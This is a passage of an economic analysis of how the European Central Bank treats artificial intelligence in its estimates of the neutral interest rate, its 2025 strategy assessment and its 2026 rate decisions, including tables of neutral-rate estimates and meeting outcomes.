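In its overview of the 2025 strategy, the ECB (2025) wrote that r* "may have increased somewhat" since the 2021 review but was still significantly lower than before the global financial crisis. It added that the uncertainty was large.

Nickel and colleagues compare several methods behind this finding:

- Some estimates use surveys of analysts, subtracting the inflation they expect in the long run from the interest rate they expect.
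- Others extract long-run expectations from bond yields.
- Semi-structural models infer r* from the behaviour of output and inflation. If both stay weak although interest rates are low, for example, r* is probably low as well.
- Purely statistical models separate the slow trend in real interest rates from short-term swings.
- A full model of the euro area economy calculates the rate that would keep it in balance.

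Taken together, the estimates rose from somewhat below zero before 2020 to slightly above zero in 2024. But most of the increase came from market-based methods and semi-structural models, whose estimates may partly reflect the ECB's own rate increases. Nickel and colleagues think it unlikely that the slow structural forces had, on balance, raised r*. The increase is therefore poor evidence of an AI effect.

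Ageing is the best understood of these forces and may have lowered r* by about 1.5 percentage points since the mid-1980s. People who expect to live longer save more for retirement, and firms with fewer workers need less equipment. The euro area had 39 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2024 and is projected to have 61 by 2050, so the downward pressure on r* should continue.

Nickel and colleagues name digitalisation and AI as one of five trends that will be key to the future of r*, but they do not estimate its effect or say whether it will raise or lower r*. They come closest in a footnote on ageing. If machines can replace scarce workers, firms have a reason to keep investing as the workforce shrinks, so ageing lowers r* by less. AI could widen the range of work in which machines can replace people. In the research they review, however, making workers easier to replace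 offsets only part of the effect of ageing.

Central bankers usually quote the neutral rate in nominal terms, which means adding 2% for inflation to r*. An ECB paper of January 2024 put the top of the range at 2.5%, according to The Standard's *ECB paper suggests two more cuts can take rates to neutral*. In February 2025 ECB staff gave a range of 1.75% to 2.25%, and the policy rate of 2% was still well inside it that December, as Harrison and Lundh (2025) noted. Joachim Nagel, the Bundesbank's president, cited a wider range from models that month, according to investingLive (2025). In June 2026 Lane said the top of the range had risen from 2.25% to 2.5% (trend.at's *EZB* (2026)).

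| Estimate | Nominal neutral rate | r*, after subtracting 2% |
|---|---|---|
| ECB paper, January 2024 | up to 2.5% | up to 0.5% |
| ECB staff, February 2025 | 1.75% to 2.25% | −0.25% to 0.25% |
| Nagel, December 2025 | 1.7% to 2.6% | −0.3% to 0.6% |
| Lane, June 2026 | up to 2.5% | up to 0.5% |

Each model also has a large margin of error, so the real uncertainty is greater than these ranges suggest. Lane did not explain the June increase in detail. In *The ECB reopens the debate on neutral*, analysts at the bank MUFG thought that investment in AI and defence could justify a higher neutral rate. But the top of the new range was no higher than that of the January 2024 range, and in October Lane said that a rise in the neutral rate due to AI was still far off, according to Bentzien's *Lane* (2026).

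### Whether estimates this wide can guide a decision

The estimates are useful when the policy rate is far from all of them. In early 2024 the policy rate was 4%, well above any range in the table, so the ECB could be fairly confident that it was restraining the economy and had room to cut. The Standard reported that many members of the Governing Council referred to the January 2024 paper when discussing interest rates.

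Estimates of the neutral rate are much less useful when the ECB's rate is close to neutral. The ECB usually moves its rate by a quarter of a point, and the ranges of estimates are two to four times as wide. At 2%, policy may be slightly tight according to one model and slightly loose according to another. Lane said in February 2025 that the neutral rate "loses some relevance" as borrowing costs approach it. In a speech that week he listed nine ways to judge how restrictive policy was, including bank lending conditions and the response of consumption and investment. He argued that no comparison with a "highly-uncertain estimate" could replace them, according to ActionForex. Nagel considered inflation projections a more reliable guide.

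Even so, Lane's remark in June 2026 affected how people saw the next decision. Another quarter-point increase would have taken the policy rate above the old top of the range, 2.25%, but not above the new one, 2.5%. Although the revision was smaller than the disagreement between the models, MUFG concluded that the case for another increase was stronger and that the ECB would need better reasons to cut afterwards.

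If AI raised r* by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, in line with the staff's productivity scenarios, the increase would be smaller than the width of the ranges and would probably not show up in the models' estimates for years. The ECB might notice it sooner, because spending and inflation would keep exceeding its forecasts at a policy rate it had thought was neutral. In 2026, even that sign would be hard to interpret because an energy shock is also pushing up inflation.

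## What the uncertainty about AI means for strategy and interest-rate decisions

The ECB has to set interest rates before it knows how AI will affect inflation or the neutral rate. Its monetary policy strategy describes how it decides under such uncertainty. When the Governing Council updated the strategy in 2025, it listed AI separately for the first time, but it based the new rules mainly on its experience with the pandemic and the energy crisis.

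### Where AI appears in the 2025 assessment

For the strategy assessment, staff wrote two papers totalling about 400 pages. The Governing Council agreed on a twelve-paragraph strategy statement and worked together on an overview note that explains it.

In the first paragraph of the statement, the ECB (2025) lists AI as one of six structural shifts, along with geopolitics, digitalisation, demography, threats to the environment and changes in the international financial system. It expects these shifts to keep inflation uncertain and perhaps make it more volatile, with larger deviations from the target in both directions. The ECB does not say in that paragraph whether AI is more likely to raise or lower inflation.

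Lagarde gave the same list when she and Lane presented the results on 30 June 2025 (Lagarde and Lane, 2025, *ECB press conference in Sintra*). Lane said the 2021 strategy had already named digitalisation, which he considered a mature trend. He explained that AI now had its own entry because it was not mature and its use by firms and governments could have a wide range of consequences. He added that the corresponding paragraph in 2021 had mostly concerned forces that kept inflation and interest rates low.

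In the overview note, the ECB describes generative AI as a new phase of digitalisation whose pace of adoption and longer-term effects "remain highly uncertain". At the end of the note, AI is the first item in a list of developments that might require changes to the strategy. The staff paper on the economic environment also lists AI among the trends that will matter for r*.

The statement has a paragraph devoted to climate change but none devoted to AI. The ECB has also changed some of its operations because of climate change, for example by shifting its corporate bond holdings towards companies with lower emissions, and has made no comparable commitment on AI. This is probably partly because climate change is an EU policy priority and affects the value of assets the ECB holds. The note also gives geopolitics and climate change, but not AI, as examples of future supply shocks, so the Council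 seems to have regarded AI more as a source of general uncertainty than as a likely next shock.

### What changed in the strategy

The 2021 strategy called for "especially forceful or persistent" action when interest rates were close to their lower limit. The new version calls for "appropriately forceful or persistent" action against large, sustained deviations from the target in either direction. Forceful action means large rate changes early on, and persistent action means keeping rates high or low for a long time. The ECB did both after the pandemic, raising rates quickly from July 2022 to September 2023 and then holding its policy rate at 4% until June 2024.

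When inflation is below target, the ECB may run out of room to cut rates, while inflation above target can speed up. According to an ECB analysis Lagarde cited in her speech *Strategy assessment* (2025), the probability of inflation expectations becoming unanchored would have exceeded 30% in 2022 and 2023 if the bank had not raised rates.

The ECB also committed to considering the risks around its main forecast, with the help of scenarios. Lagarde's example was March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. The main forecast for inflation that year was about 5%, while a war scenario showed more than 7%. Actual inflation was over 8%. She admitted that scenarios for the reopening of the economy would also have been useful in 2021, but the ECB did not publish any.

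The ECB aims to return inflation to 2% over the "medium term", and it can take longer after some shocks. In a smaller addition, it now says explicitly that it can do so only as long as inflation expectations remain anchored.

Much of this writes into the strategy the clarity, flexibility and humility that Lagarde called for in 2023. The unchanged 2% target provides the clarity. For flexibility, the ECB kept the criteria she described then, and it now also wants its other instruments to be easier to adjust. The Council also made scenarios, one of her examples of humility, part of how it makes decisions. It could have adopted all of these changes even if generative AI had not existed.

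### The Bologna speech

Lagarde gave AI a much larger role in *Technology, fragmentation and the new uncertainty*, a lecture in Bologna on 5 March 2026. She used the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A merchant with records of many voyages faces a risk, because he can estimate the probability of losing a ship. Under uncertainty, the conditions that produced the records are changing, so the old probabilities may no longer apply. Lagarde argued that AI and the fragmentation of the world economy were moving the world from measurable risk to "genuine uncertainty". In her view, even the 2008 financial crisis had been a shock within a stable structure.

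Lagarde illustrated the range of outcomes by saying that AI could raise annual productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points, while severe fragmentation could reduce world output by up to 7% over a decade. Over ten years, an extra 1.5 points a year would make workers about 16% more productive. But the 1.5-point figure is a Goldman Sachs estimate from 2023, and the ECB staff's own scenarios for the euro area add up to only 2% to 4%. Lagarde's figure therefore makes the range of possible benefits from AI look wider than her own staff's work would.

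Her main argument was that AI and fragmentation affect each other. AI chips depend on machines from the Netherlands, factories in Taiwan and minerals refined in China. By one estimate she cited, giving each major region its own complete chip industry would cost over $1 trillion upfront and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. Developers also need customers around the world to recover the cost of training their models. She concluded that countries should cooperate, even with rivals, on supply chains and the most dangerous uses of AI.

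Lagarde did not apply this to inflation, but it matters for the ECB because the more firms rely on AI, the more a trade conflict over chips would raise their costs. AI could then make the economy more productive on average but also more exposed to supply shocks.

Lagarde recommended that policymakers facing uncertainty use scenarios and comparisons with more distant history, such as the 1920s, when new technologies spread while world trade weakened. The ECB scenarios she listed covered Russian gas, war in the Middle East, trade and defence spending, but not AI, which is harder to put into a scenario. For an energy shock, staff can vary the price of oil and how long it stays high, and they have decades of data on the effects. For AI, they would have to make assumptions about adoption, who receives the gains and whether people spend them in advance, and these assumptions largely determine whether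 inflation rises or falls in the scenario.

### How the rules could apply to AI

In *Navigating energy shocks*, a speech on 25 March 2026, Lagarde explained how the ECB would respond to a supply shock. If the shock is small and short, the ECB "looks through" it, leaving rates alone because a change would take effect too late. If inflation rises well above the target but not for very long, a "measured adjustment" may be right. If the ECB expects a large and lasting deviation from the target, it acts forcefully or persistently.

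She was talking about energy, and the ECB has published no such guide for AI. The following three cases apply its rules to AI, but they are not ECB policy.

Suppose first that the construction of data centres makes electricity and chips more expensive. If the affected goods make up 3% of household spending and their prices rise by 10%, the general price level rises by 0.3%. Inflation then returns to its old rate unless prices keep rising. The ECB would probably not raise interest rates in response. It would have reason to act if many other firms raised their prices, if workers demanded higher wages to compensate, or if construction in Europe pushed total demand above potential output. The last would be a demand shock, which justifies a stronger response. Even a small price increase is harder to ignore when inflation is already far above the target, as it was in 2026.

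If AI makes firms permanently more productive and lowers their costs, the effect on inflation may still be temporary, and the ECB's response depends on that effect. If inflation fell to 1.7% for a year, the ECB could look through it. One reason to do so, mentioned in the overview note, is that low rates after a temporary favourable shock can lead to financial excesses. If inflation was likely to stay near 1% for several years, the ECB would have to support demand, because it considers inflation below the target as undesirable as inflation above it.

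If AI also raises the neutral rate, the ECB may not need to cut rates to support demand, because the same policy rate would then restrain the economy less. It would still need to cut if that were not enough to bring inflation back up.

The remaining case is a collapse in AI share prices. Shares are not part of the consumer price index, so the ECB would respond only to the effects on spending, lending and eventually inflation. According to the overview note, it does not systematically raise rates to restrain financial booms or cut them after a crash. If the losses fell mainly on American investors and European demand held up, it would probably do nothing. If households and firms spent much less, inflation and output would both fall, and the ECB would cut rates. It would cut quickly if rates were in danger of reaching their lower limit. If lending markets stopped working properly, it could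 also buy bonds or make longer-term loans to banks.

### The rate decisions of 2026

The ECB began 2026 with a policy rate of 2% and inflation close to its target. Lagarde said in March that, without the war in Iran, the ECB would probably have raised its growth forecast and lowered its inflation forecast. Investment in digitalisation was already strengthening then, so it was apparently not causing much inflation in the euro area. Then energy prices rose. In June the ECB raised interest rates for the first time since September 2023 (Il Foglio, *The ECB raises interest rates. This is the second increase in 2026*, 2026).

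| Meeting | Policy rate | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 June | Raised from 2% to 2.25% | Inflation was 3.2% in May, and the ECB did not expect it to return to 2% until late 2027 |
| 22–23 July | Held at 2.25% | Inflation had fallen to 2.8% in June, and wages showed little reaction to energy prices |
| 10 September | Raised to 2.5% | The ECB expected inflation to stay well above its target for an extended period |
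| 29 October | Held at 2.5% | Inflation was 3.8% in September, and energy cost 18.9% more than a year earlier |

The latest decision was in October. EconoTimes' *ECB Holds Rates as Annual Euro Area Inflation Reaches 3.8%* (2026) reported that energy costs were both adding to price risks and threatening growth.

In *Back to basics in an uncertain environment* (2026), her opening speech at the Sintra forum on 29 June, Lagarde defended the June rate increase. She said the ECB could again rely on ordinary rate changes because Europe had become more resilient and rates were no longer near their lower limit. But supply shocks had become more frequent, and she expected the ECB to be in an "intermediate zone" more often, where a shock is too large to ignore but does not require a forceful response.

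Lagarde rejected the idea that the June rate increase was insurance against something that might not happen. According to the ECB's analysis, inflation would have stayed above 2% in 2027 and 2028 if rates had not changed. Staff had also prepared scenarios with higher and lower energy prices, and the increase was justified in all of them.

Lagarde did not mention AI in her Sintra speech, although it became the main subject of the forum. She put more trust in forecasts than she had in Bologna, where she had said that models based on the old world were not a sufficient guide. In Sintra she pointed out that forecast errors since the start of the war had been very small. The two speeches are compatible if Knight's uncertainty applies more to AI than to energy, where the ECB has had much recent practice. But the method she described in Sintra would be harder to use for AI. In June, a higher rate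 suited every scenario. With AI, an investment boom would require higher rates and a share price collapse lower ones, so the ECB might not find one decision that suits every scenario. It would then have to judge which scenario was more likely, or move in small steps and wait.

The ECB's published account, *Meeting of 22-23 July 2026* (2026), is the best record of how the Council discusses AI. Members thought the AI boom was supporting the world economy as a positive demand shock. Firms had told the ECB of price increases of more than 10% for memory chips. But members also thought AI might replace some workers and weaken workers' bargaining position, which would make energy prices less likely to push up wages. They also saw a growing risk of a sell-off in AI shares, and heavy borrowing by investors could make the damage to the euro area worse.

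These effects point in different directions, and the Council did not try to add them up. Staff attributed the rise in inflation almost entirely to energy supply, with virtually no contribution from demand in the euro area. On the decision itself, members argued about the war, energy prices, wages and expectations. All accepted leaving rates unchanged, but some would not have opposed an increase, because they thought rates would have to rise further in every scenario and waiting would gain little.

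The increase on 10 September followed the same reasoning. In *Monetary policy statement*, Lagarde and Vujčić (2026) attributed the continuing pressure on prices to the conflict in the Middle East. The new projections showed inflation averaging 3.0% in 2026, 2.5% in 2027 and 2.1% in 2028. Lagarde called the increase a "no-brainer" and said it was unanimous, according to Continuum Economics' *ECB Hikes by 25bp to 2.5%, leaves the door open*. Central Banking's *ECB implements second 25bp hike of year* (2026) reported that higher energy prices had still not shown up in wage data.

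In her answers to journalists that day, Lagarde described AI's large financing needs as a "key driver", apparently of the rise in bond yields, which she said was not specific to the euro area (FXStreet's *Lagarde speech* (2026)). So in 2026, AI influenced the ECB's view of growth, financial markets and some individual prices, but the ECB raised rates because of energy.

### Criticism of the assessment

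RTÉ reported that some members of the Governing Council wanted the 2025 assessment to be more self-critical about the very low rates and large bond purchases of the previous decade, and wanted to change the phrase "especially forceful", which people associated with those policies. The Council changed the phrase but kept the word "forceful" after an internal fight, according to the Khaleej Times, and the statement contained little criticism of past policy.

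Lagarde answered that the 2% target and the medium-term approach had held up well, so she saw no need to reopen them. She called the result "evolution, not revolution". In the overview note, which is somewhat more critical than the short statement, the ECB concedes that central banks' losses after rates rose were more severe than expected in 2021, and that firm promises about future policy can make it harder to respond when conditions change. In March 2026, Lagarde said more directly that such promises had limited the ECB's ability to act in 2022. Still, the ECB judged its past instruments effective overall and kept them all.

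Basis Point Insight's *The European Central Bank's Monetary-Policy Revolution* also objected that if the ECB acts as a risk manager, weighing the side effects of every measure, it could tolerate larger or longer deviations from its target. The ECB answers that it can be patient only while expectations remain anchored, and Lagarde has called the commitment to 2% unconditional.

The ECB's record in 2026 is open to both readings. It raised rates twice, although a supply shock had caused the inflation and it expected growth of only 0.9%. But with a policy rate of 2.5% and projected inflation of 2.5% for 2027, the real policy rate is about zero, which is close to most estimates of r*. Policy is therefore roughly neutral while inflation is almost twice the target. The ECB's rules allow a smaller response to supply shocks, so this is defensible as long as longer-term inflation expectations stay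 near 2%.

The assessment is also vague about AI. The Council named AI as a reason to expect larger deviations from the target, but did not explain how AI would cause them or what evidence would show this. Some vagueness was reasonable in mid-2025, when there was little data, and the ECB acknowledges in the overview note that such changes are hard to predict. But the next assessment is not expected until 2030, a long time given how quickly AI is developing. The ECB could be more specific without a new strategy by publishing AI scenarios alongside its regular projections, as it already does for energy.
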